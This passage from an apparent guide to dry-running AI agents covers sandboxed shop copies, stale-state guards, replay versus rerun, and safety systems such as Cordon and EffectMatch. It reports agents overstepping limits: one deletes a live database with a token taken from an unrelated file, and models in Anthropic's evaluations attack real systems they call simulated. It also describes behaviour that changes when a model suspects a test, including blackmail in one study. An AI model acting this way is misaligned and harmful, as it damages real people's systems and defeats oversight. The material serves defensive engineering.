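A substitute that approves every refund doesn't show the owner what the agent does when the payment company refuses one because the card has expired or the payment is too old. The agent might report the failure, retry, or look for another way to return the money. The owner can test this by making the substitute refuse the refund for order 1058. Many payment services also accept a request at once and report the outcome later. If the substitute never reports the outcome, the refund stays pending in the copy for the rest of the run, and a careful agent may treat this as a fault.

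### Where the copy differs from the shop

Forking a running system gives the closest copy, since it starts with the same settings, data and software. A copy installed from scratch starts with the default settings. If the owner once changed the default for customer emails in the live shop but not in the copy, the email checkbox will start in the wrong state, and the dry run will be wrong about whether customers would get an email. To prevent this, the owner would have to compare the settings that affect the task, section by section. Even a forked copy stops matching when it switches to substitutes, because the shop may show a banner such as "test mode" or offer different payment options.

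The data in a copy also goes out of date. A copy from last week doesn't contain orders 1057 and 1058 if the customer placed them yesterday. It may also lack a message from this morning explaining that the first customer wanted both parcels.

Small test copies cause a different error. With 30 orders, the whole list fits on one page, and the agent can compare every order with every other. The live shop may have 3,000 orders on 60 pages, so the agent has to search, filter or remember what it saw earlier, and it has many more chances to confuse similar orders. Copy-on-write removes one reason for using a small sample, because branching a large folder takes about as much time and storage as branching a small one, but it doesn't recreate the live shop's traffic. If the real admin page takes eight seconds to respond on a busy afternoon, the agent may click Confirm twice, even though it never did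 so in the copy.

Nobody else works in the copy, whereas in the live shop a colleague may be packing order 1042 while the agent cancels it. To test how the agent reacts to such interference, the owner could have a person or a script change some orders during the dry run, but this covers only the changes that somebody thought of.

An agent that suspects it is in a test may also act more or less carefully than it otherwise would. Anthropic's experiments, described below, offer some evidence on this.

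### Personal data and secrets in the copy

A faithful copy of the shop contains every customer's name, address and purchases, so it gives the data a second place to leak from. Test systems are often less protected than live ones because people think of them as unimportant. If the agent works through the screen, the customer data in its screenshots goes to the model's host, just as it would from the live shop.

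The owner can replace the personal details with invented ones before the agent starts. This works better than masking screenshots because the owner can change the database itself and give every order from one customer the same invented name. The owner should also replace the email addresses with ones that belong to the shop, so that if the copy reaches a real mail server despite the precautions, the messages go to the owner and not to customers.

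However, replacement can remove details the task needs. A delivery note such as "second one is for my neighbour" matters for the decision but may also contain the neighbour's name. Somebody has to edit such notes carefully or let the agent see them unedited.

Secrets are more dangerous than customer records, because the agent can use them to act on live services. The shop's configuration holds keys for the payment service and the mail server, and perhaps one for the warehouse. If the owner forks running software, deleting the keys from the files isn't enough, because a program usually reads its keys at startup and keeps them in memory. The forked shop could then keep using the live payment key even though no file in the copy contains it.

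Forking a live shop can also copy its pending work. If five emails are waiting to go out, the original and the copy could each send all five before the agent has done anything. It is safer to copy the stored data first, then replace the keys and empty the mail queue in the copy before starting its software. The owner can then fork that running test shop as often as the dry run requires.

### The PocketOS deletion

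An accident in April 2026 shows how a copy can fail when nothing confines the agent to it. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, used an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate instance for testing changes. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

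The agent needed an access token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. But Railway's tokens weren't limited to particular operations or environments, so this one could also delete the volume that held the live database. The agent sent one request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates it to 24 April.

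The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their reservations. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The restored database no longer matched the outside world. PocketOS's newest customers had no account in it, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. This is the same mismatch as $(s'_0, w_k)$, but here it affected the live system. Railway later recovered the lost data, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported, and changed its service so that deletions through this route no longer take effect immediately.

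Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and his post is one party's account. It includes the agent's written explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. That fits what happened, but a model asked why it did something produces plausible text that may not describe what led to the action.

PocketOS's staging environment was a separate instance, but it wasn't isolated from the live one, because the agent could read a live credential and connect to the service that accepted it. The agent deleted the database volume even though Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own prohibited running destructive commands without a request. The rollback systems above wouldn't have saved the database either, since they would have restored the agent's files but not the deleted volume. If the token had worked only in staging, Railway would have rejected the deletion.

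### What an action log would have shown

If a recording executor had withheld the agent's shell commands, the log would have contained a web request to Railway with the operation `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning with `3d2c42fb`. A reviewer would have had a good chance of stopping the request based on the operation alone, because deleting storage is an odd way to fix mismatched credentials.

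But the entry doesn't name the environment or mention the backups. A reviewer who knew the agent was working in staging might have assumed, as the agent apparently did, that the volume belonged to staging, and let the agent delete what looked like disposable test data. To learn that the request would erase the live database and its backups, the reviewer would have had to look up the identifier and know how Railway stored backups.

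How the log presents the command also matters. The word `volumeDelete` comes near the end, after Railway's address and the token, so a summary that cuts off long commands, as Architect's does, might have shown only a request to Railway. The clearest warning sign was that the agent opened an unrelated file and took a token from it. Because this was a read, a recording dry run would have carried it out and not listed it among the withheld actions.

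For such a case, a useful log would include the reads that led to each withheld action. The executor would also look up each identifier in the live system as it records the request. With the volume's name and environment beside the identifier, the reviewer wouldn't have needed to guess.

### Anthropic's evaluation runs

PocketOS's agent had information that a live system existed, whereas Anthropic's models, in a set of cybersecurity tests, had instructions saying they had no access to the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what happened when they did have access.

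In the tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments. Each prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the machines were connected to the internet. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its runs for similar cases. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the access.

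Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same exercise, whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. The model couldn't reach its fictional target, found the real company and attacked it, gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on, treating the company as part of the exercise.

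In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software on the public internet, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that releasing it would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, and never revisited that conclusion.

The third model, an internal research model, also treated the real systems it attacked as simulated for most of its run. It later recognised that its target belonged to a real company unconnected to the exercise, and it stopped without being told to, the only one of the three to do so.

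In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed that view in a longer follow-up assessment (Anthropic, 2026), which added a fourth incident from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and raised the total to seven runs. Anthropic also wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whichever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

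The evidence for bias comes mainly from showing a model the same information in a different setting. Anthropic gave each tool result from the Mythos 5 run to a fresh instance of the same model, without the rest of the history. The fresh instances judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident.

Anthropic also restarted the run at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and edited the preceding text. When the text contained stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of cases. Only a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet stopped it from following its original plan.

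The research model's decision to stop was also not reliably repeated. When Anthropic restarted it from the moment of recognition and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of attempts. Another model simulated the outside systems' responses in these restarts, so the percentages may not match what would happen on the real internet. Even so, the results make it hard to count on an agent noticing that it has left its copy.

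### What the incidents mean for a dry run

In Anthropic's exercises, unlike in an office task, the prompts told the models to attack computers, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but it is judging its own models, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently. An agent that cancels orders has no reason to attack anybody, but an ordinary click on Confirm could still cause harm through a gap in the copy.

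Telling the agent that it is in a copy doesn't close such a gap and may make the consequences worse. An agent that believes the customers are invented has less reason to worry about emailing them, so if the copy uses the live mail server, the agent is more likely to send real emails. Anthropic suggests that its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had clearly explained which systems were in scope. For the shop, that would mean naming the one address where the agent may work, instead of assuring it generally that nothing is real.

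Such instructions help most when they are recent. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the Mythos 5 run near the points where the model had taken harmful actions. The model stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. An owner who states the scope only at the start of a long run may therefore get less protection than the wording suggests.

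The research model's run also shows why a broken copy can be risky. Its original target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model began looking elsewhere because it had no way to abandon the task. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model did so within four turns in every restart from that point. The agent in the shop's dry run should have a similar way to stop if the substitute payment service crashes, because otherwise it may look for one that works.

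A copy can make an agent look more reckless than it would be on the live system. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and tested newer models in it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. But the original incidents show that a model may say the same thing when it is false, so an owner can't dismiss a bad result in the copy just because the agent called it a test.

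A series of clean runs is weak evidence that the sandbox's boundary holds. Six incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If every run had the same chance of an incident, 1,000 runs in a row would all be clean about 96% of the time, even with the connection open throughout. The real incidents clustered in a few exercises, so most environments could have produced clean runs for even longer. Anthropic names two precautions that would have exposed the problem sooner: checking every path to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs as they ran.

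The shop owner can check the boundary without using the agent. From inside the copy, the owner tries to open the live shop, contact the payment company and send a message to their own inbox. All three attempts should fail because the network refuses the connection, not because a password is missing. The program that talks to the model needs the internet, so it should run outside the copy and pass in only the agent's actions.

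## From a clean dry run to the real run

On Monday evening, the owner runs the duplicate-order task in a sandboxed copy of the shop. The agent cancels orders 1042 and 1058, asks about the emails, unticks the box and changes nothing else. On Tuesday morning, the owner gives it access to the live shop and expects the same result. The owner is assuming that the live shop is still in the state the copy started from, that the agent will make the same choices, and that the lack of real stakes on Monday didn't change how it behaved. Any of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

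### When the shop has changed

The owner approves an action $a$ when the shop is in state $s$, but the action runs later, when the shop is in state $s^*$. So the owner approved a change from $s$ to $T(s, a)$, but the live shop goes from $s^*$ to $T(s^*, a)$. Suppose the owner approved cancelling order 1042 on Monday, when it was a duplicate of 1041. Overnight, a colleague noticed this first pair of orders and cancelled 1041. Running the approved action on Tuesday would then cancel the customer's only order.

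Doing the dry run right before the real run makes such surprises less likely but can't rule them out. Even in the real run, the agent looks at the shop before it acts, and the shop can change in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

For screen agents, the delay is long enough to matter. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The time between the screenshot and the resulting action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu mainly studied deliberate interference, in which another program on the same computer changes the screen during the delay. In one experiment, the agent tried to click an order button, but a different window received the click in all 45 trials. An ordinary new order that pushes the list down a row can misdirect a click in the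 same way.

Xu's remedy takes a second screenshot just before the click and cancels the click if the screen has changed. The program compares the area around the target, then the rest of the screen, then the list of open windows. The check added less than 0.1 seconds per action. It stopped the click in all 180 trials with visible interference and raised no false alarms in 30 trials without any.

But when the interference left no visible trace, the program stopped only one click in 45, and that was because of an unrelated animation. The check compares $O(s)$ with $O(s^*)$, so it can't detect a difference that the screen doesn't show. If the order page doesn't refresh itself, it will look the same after the warehouse has packed order 1042. The check might also be too sensitive for a busy shop, because it cancels a click when more than 0.2% of the pixels away from the target have changed. Xu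 set that limit on a quiet desktop, and a new order appearing in the list could exceed it.

### Late and outdated clicks

Making the agent faster would shorten the delay but wouldn't solve the problem by itself. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) distinguishes four ways timing can spoil an action. The agent may never see a change that matters. It may decide from an old screenshot even though a newer one is available. It may commit to an action that is correct at that moment but wrong by the time the application receives it. Or the action may arrive after the deadline.

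To test this, they built five small tasks and ran each with an interface that waited for the agent and with one that kept changing. In one task, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B had to click a notification within 4 seconds. It always succeeded when the interface waited and always failed when it didn't, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond. In two other tasks, success also fell from 100% to 0%, even though the agent met the deadline. In one it clicked where a balloon had been, and in the other it followed a trading signal that had since reversed.

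In a sandboxed copy that nobody else is using, almost nothing changes while the agent decides what to do, so a clean run there can't reveal any of these failures.

Once the agent's software notices a change, it can carry out the original action, ask the model again, or adjust only the outdated detail, such as the click position. Chen and Wang compared these responses over 100 trials each:

| What changed while the model was deciding | Keep the action | Ask the model again | Update the detail |
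|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moved at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moved at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumped once, then stayed still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changed once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Asking again can make things worse because it added as much as 6.1 seconds, and the balloon kept moving during that time. An update took about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang wrote the updates specifically for each task. An update also can't help when the action itself has become wrong, as with the reversed trading signal.

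In the shop, most changes are more like the single jump than the steady movement. If a new order shifts the list, updating the position of order 1042 is enough. If the customer has written that they want both parcels, the model has to decide again, and it will usually have time.

### Guards for tool calls

A tool call that specifies order 1042 can't change the wrong row, but the order may have changed since the agent read it. The executor can guard against this by attaching a condition to the write, so that the database makes the change only if the condition holds at that moment, though choosing the condition is difficult.

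In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of guard on 16 operations, such as cancelling a queued job or granting someone a role. The strictest guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed. A version guard blocks it if the record's version number, which rises with every edit, has changed. A predicate guard checks only the facts that make the action acceptable. For each operation, the researchers introduced some changes that made the action unsafe and others that didn't matter, such as a new audit entry.

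In scripted tests on a PostgreSQL database, where a change always fell between the check and the write if there was room for one, writing without a guard was unsafe in 45.5% of cases. So was checking the conditions first and writing in a separate step. None of the three guards allowed an unsafe write in these tests, but they differed greatly in how often they blocked safe ones:

| Guard | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions completed safely, out of all cases |
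|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The action's conditions no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80% figure depends on the mix of changes Zheng and colleagues chose. In a separate test with 16 programs writing at random times, the version guard blocked safe actions in 4.8% of attempts when few of the other writes were harmless, and in 45.5% when most were harmless.

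The predicate guard protects only against problems written into its conditions, although it looks best in the table. The researchers also tried five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that had expired or a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete. The predicate guard let all five through. The version guard stopped three, because those had changed the record itself.

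Suppose the shop's predicate guard requires orders 1041 and 1042 to be open and 1042 to be unshipped. If a colleague had cancelled 1041, the guard would block the cancellation of 1042. But it would allow the cancellation if someone had added a note saying that the customer wants both parcels, because its conditions don't cover notes. A version guard would block the cancellation and let the owner read the note, provided that adding a note counts as changing the order. It would also block the cancellation after an irrelevant note, such as one about gift wrap.

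The executor must take the version number from its own record of what the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model had copied into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests, and sometimes that number happened to match the record's new version.

An agent may retry an action after it is blocked. In a test where every retry was unsafe, agents retried after 48.2% of blocks when the executor reported only that the version had changed and returned a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried after 1.6% when it reported the condition that had failed and the current value. These were small open models, so larger ones may respond differently, but providing a clear explanation takes the executor almost no extra work.

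### Replaying the log or running the agent again

After approving a dry run, the owner can either replay it, so that the executor carries out exactly the recorded actions, or rerun the agent with execution switched on. Tools often provide a rerun, although the word "approve" suggests a replay. GitHub recommends repeating staged previews until the output looks correct and then switching staging off, after which the agent produces new output. Reacher advises checking the logged commands, disabling dry-run mode and running the workflow again. In both cases, the owner hasn't reviewed what the agent does in the real run.

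| | Replay | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that run | The ones the owner reviewed | Whatever the agent chooses this time |
| Order 1058 has shipped since the dry run | The executor still requests the cancellation | The agent can notice and leave the order alone |
| A later action needs the refund's reference number | The executor uses the one from the dry run | The agent can use the real one |
| The dialog has moved on the screen | Recorded clicks may miss | The agent can find it again |

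Replay works best for a short list of tool calls that name their targets, don't depend on each other's results, and have guards against changed state. The two cancellation calls fit this description. Recorded clicks don't, and neither does a log in which a later action uses a placeholder result from the executor. If an action fails during replay, the executor should stop, because the agent isn't there to adapt the rest.

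A rerun can adapt, but it may also go wrong in a new way. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of choosing the same action at each step as it did in the dry run, provided it has made the same choices so far. The chance that it repeats all $n$ steps is

$$0.95^n, \qquad \text{so for 20 steps} \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Even at 99% per step, it would repeat all 20 only about 82% of the time.

How often two runs agree depends on what counts as the same action. Zheng and colleagues collected requests from four small models twice, on different hardware but with the same scenarios and random seeds. The models chose the same action in 96% to 100% of cases, but the version number in the request, which they only had to copy, matched in as few as 57% of cases for one model. Likewise, an agent in the shop might choose to cancel order 1042 every time but set the notification option differently from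 one run to the next.

Many differences between the log and the rerun don't matter. If the agent opens 1058 before 1042, the rerun no longer matches the log, but the shop ends up in the same state. The 36% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a rerun goes well, but it does show that the owner shouldn't assume the rerun will follow the reviewed log.

The owner can combine the two methods by rerunning the agent and letting the executor carry out only changes that match an entry in the approved log. Any other change waits for the owner's approval. This catches a change with a different notification setting and still allows the steps to run in a different order, though the owner may have to answer more questions.

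### How much repeated dry runs can show

If one clean dry run shows only one course that the agent might take, the owner can do more of them. Let $p$ be the chance that a run goes wrong. If the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ in a row are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a series at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

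where the approximation is good once $n$ is about 30 or more. This is the usual upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rates that remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 95% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 30 | Up to about 10% |
| 100 | Up to 3% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |

An agent that makes a mistake in one run out of ten could still produce 30 clean runs. If the owner ran that agent once a day, it would go wrong about three times a month. A single bad run among the 30 would raise the highest plausible error rate to about 15%. The same arithmetic applies to the 30 trials in which Xu's check raised no false alarm, so the check might still interrupt nearly one safe click in ten.

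These limits also assume that the dry runs resemble the real ones. If the owner starts all 30 from the same checkpoint, they measure only how much the model's choices vary in one situation. They don't show how it would handle an order list with three identical orders, or one where a customer has asked to keep both parcels. Using 30 different lists, including some awkward ones, would be better, although the result then depends on how well those lists represent the shop's real orders.

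Repeating previews until one looks right, as GitHub suggests, can also mislead the owner. Suppose half of all runs contain a mistake. In five attempts, the chance of at least one clean preview is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%, even if none of the owner's adjustments helped. The adjustments may well have helped, but one clean preview isn't enough to establish that. The owner should count only runs made after the last change to the instructions, the model or the tools.

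### When the agent thinks it is in a test

More dry runs don't help if the agent knows or suspects in all of them that its actions have no consequences, and so behaves differently than it would in the real run. In the earlier notation, the agent's choice depends on everything it has observed, so a message about the dry run or a customer called "Test Customer 1" can change that choice.

The best-known comparison comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. In the experiment, models worked for fictional companies and faced either replacement or a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's new direction. Some blackmailed an official. In one version, the instructions told Claude to assess whether the situation was a test or a real deployment before acting. According to a first-person account of the study in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Claude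 blackmailed somebody in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was an evaluation.

This is a large difference, but the model decided for itself in each run whether the scenario was real; the researchers didn't assign that belief. The runs it called real may therefore have differed in other ways, and what the model wrote may not have been what guided it. The model was Claude Opus 4, according to a passage that Willison quotes, and the researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few alternatives to blackmail. The figures show that a model's behaviour in runs it regards as tests can be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, but they don't predict how a current agent would treat an order list.

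More recent evidence also links suspicion of a test to greater care, though less strongly. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks with simulated robots. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the episodes in which the model seemed to suspect an evaluation were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models also had a lower share of unsafe episodes when they seemed to suspect an evaluation. But in one episode, a model wrote that the correct behaviour in a simulated evaluation might be to refuse, decided that it was probably meant to do the task, and carried out the unsafe instruction. *SayDo* concluded that awareness of being evaluated didn't appear to influence outcomes systematically.

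The same belief can also make an agent less careful. This seems to have happened in Anthropic's evaluation incidents, where models attacked real systems that they had described as simulated. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports a run in which a model decided it was in a constructed test of its abilities and then tried solutions outside its permitted scope, although the researchers doubt that such awareness was the main cause of the behaviour they saw.

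Both results could depend on how the model interprets the situation. It has a reason to be cautious if it thinks somebody is testing its caution, and a reason to get the task done if it thinks somebody is testing its ability or that nobody can be harmed. In the shop, an agent that knows about the dry run might ask about the ticked box because it looks like a trap, or leave it ticked because no customer will receive the email. The owner can't correct for this effect without knowing whether it makes the agent more or less cautious.

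### Telling the agent or hiding the dry run

Hiding the dry run from an agent only works if the copy is very convincing. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after equipment that a simulated crew depended on. They worked out that it was a simulation from initial readings of zero, timestamps that counted up from zero, and placeholder names. One agent identified the simulation program from its sensor names and reporting conventions. Another read files outside its workspace and found test material labelled as a test.

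The researchers ran the simulation for 24 hours before each test, used realistic dates and renamed the equipment. After these and other corrections, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports, though they may still have suspected one. In its own audits, Anthropic selects transcripts in which the model doesn't mention an evaluation, but it likewise considers this "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

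Some of the cues in the shop's copy, such as the replaced email addresses, are there for safety. If someone restored the real addresses to make the copy more convincing, any email that leaked out of it would reach customers.

An agent that isn't told it's in a dry run may be more careful, which helps if its actions leak out of a sandboxed copy into the real system. But in a dry run that only records actions, the agent may retry the withheld ones or look for another way to do them. Not telling it causes fewer problems in a good sandboxed copy, where the agent's actions work.

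The owner can test whether the information matters by running the task in the copy several times with the notice and several times without it. A small number of runs will reveal only a large effect. For example, if the agent left the box ticked in 12 of 20 runs with the notice and 6 of 20 without it, the difference could still be due to chance.

GitHub's staged mode largely avoids the choice, because the agent receives the same accurate reply as in a live run. The shop owner could apply the same principle by holding back the agent's changes in every run and telling the agent so. A dry run and a real run would then differ only after the agent has finished, when a person or a program decides whether to release the changes.

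### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. Cordon treats a whole task as one transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The agent's file edits go into a shadow copy, which the agent sees in later steps but nobody else does. Cordon holds messages and other outside requests in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks all the changes together, then either applies the edits and releases the requests or discards both.

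Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce each change. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading the log is necessary and sending a message is normal, so a program that checks each action separately might approve both. Cordon can block the message because it has recorded that the content came from a log containing a secret.

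The researchers tested this on 45 workflows, each designed to end in a harmful effect. Without protection, the effect occurred in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon prevented it in all 45. However, the researchers built the workflows around risks that become visible only across a whole task, which Cordon was designed to detect, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. On samples from two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When somebody approved every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

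Cordon helps with a rerun in the shop because the owner reviews the changes from the actual run. If the agent unticked the box on Monday but leaves it ticked this time, both emails stay in the outbox, where the owner can delete them before any customer sees one.

Cordon offers less protection when the shop has changed since the dry run. Its nine rules cover matters such as secrets, permissions and approvals, and limit each approval to a particular action, destination and period. None requires order 1042 to still be unshipped, so the owner would need to add the kind of guard that Zheng and colleagues tested.

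Every tool that changes something has to pass through Cordon and declare what it reads, writes and sends. Cordon rejects tools that can't do this or records them as outside its protection. Cordon can hold back a refund request, but then the agent can't use the payment company's answer during the task. Once Cordon has released a message or a payment, it can only record what happened and help somebody compensate for it.

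### EffectMatch

An approved action can have effects that nobody approved. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The request is correct and the database reports success, but a trigger (code the database runs automatically after a change) also creates a notification. The shop's cancellation email could arise the same way.

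Their system, EffectMatch, therefore compares lasting changes instead of requests. Before the action runs, the application that uses the agent lists the changes it approves, which we can call $A$. EffectMatch ties this approval to the current state and to a single use. If the relevant state changes first, the approval is no longer valid. EffectMatch then runs the action inside an open database transaction and collects all the resulting changes, $E$, including those made by triggers. It commits the transaction only if

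$$E \text{ is complete} \qquad \text{and} \qquad E = A.$$

Otherwise it cancels the transaction and saves that decision, so that later steps don't continue as if the action had succeeded. The shop would also need to use EffectMatch's option to compare individual records and values. If EffectMatch only counted the changes to each table, cancelling 1041 would look the same as cancelling 1042.

The largest test used 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, each run three times. EffectMatch saved the results of all 618 clean runs. It saved none of the incorrect results that the researchers created by leaving out or duplicating a change. A simpler system that rejected any run containing a tool error rejected 21 correct results, because the agent had encountered an error and then recovered.

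In this test, $A$ came from previously saved clean runs, so the test shows that the comparison works when it is given the right answer, but not how hard that answer is to write. For 12 tasks, the researchers independently derived $A$ from the request, the starting data and the business rules. EffectMatch saved all 36 clean results and rejected all 117 incorrect ones.

The researchers also ran three agent setups on six tasks, for a total of 108 runs with and without EffectMatch. Every run reached the correct result, though EffectMatch failed to save three of them until the researchers fixed how it handled the end of a run. Since no agent made a mistake, this test couldn't show whether EffectMatch would catch one. The results are also weak evidence of how the agents would do on other tasks.

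The test with saved runs suggests that the owner can record what changed in the sandboxed copy during a clean dry run, check that list, and make it the approved outcome for the real run. The agent can then take different steps as long as it reaches the same result, so the low chance of repeating all 20 steps exactly would no longer matter much. In the tests on the 12 tasks, EffectMatch accepted the 27 of 36 runs with a duplicated change that still ended in the approved state.

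The owner still has to check the list of changes carefully. Zhang and colleagues warn that letting the agent define the approved outcome would make the check meaningless. If the agent left the box ticked on Monday and the owner overlooked the email in the list, EffectMatch would treat the email as approved on Tuesday. The comparison also has to ignore values that will differ between the copy and the live shop, such as the numbers a system assigns to new records. Tying the approval to the current state could also let harmless edits cancel valid approvals, as with the version guard, unless the owner chooses carefully which parts of the state count.

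How much EffectMatch can prevent depends on the system that carries out the action:

| What the target system supports | Examples | What happens if the changes don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Holding changes back for inspection before they become lasting | Database transactions, drafts that somebody later publishes | EffectMatch discards them |
| Requests through a gateway that controls the only credentials and can retry without repeating the effect | Some payment services | The effect remains, but later steps stop |
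| Neither | Other outside services | The effect remains, and EffectMatch may be unable to tell what happened |

Even for a database, someone has to register the tables and triggers involved and block other routes by which the action could have lasting effects. The PostgreSQL version also locks those tables from when it reads them until it commits or cancels. In a timing test with a fixed operation, the lock lasted a few hundredths of a second. An agent that takes several seconds at each step could hold up new orders if the lock lasted for the whole task, so it would be better for the agent to prepare its changes elsewhere and lock the tables only at the end.

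An owner who runs the shop's software on their own server could use this for the order status and the stock count. On a hosted platform such as Shopify, the owner presumably can't hold open a transaction in the platform's database, so they would have to rely on a gateway and check the order afterwards. The cancellation email needs an outbox in either case, because once the shop has sent it, a check can only confirm that the customer was told.
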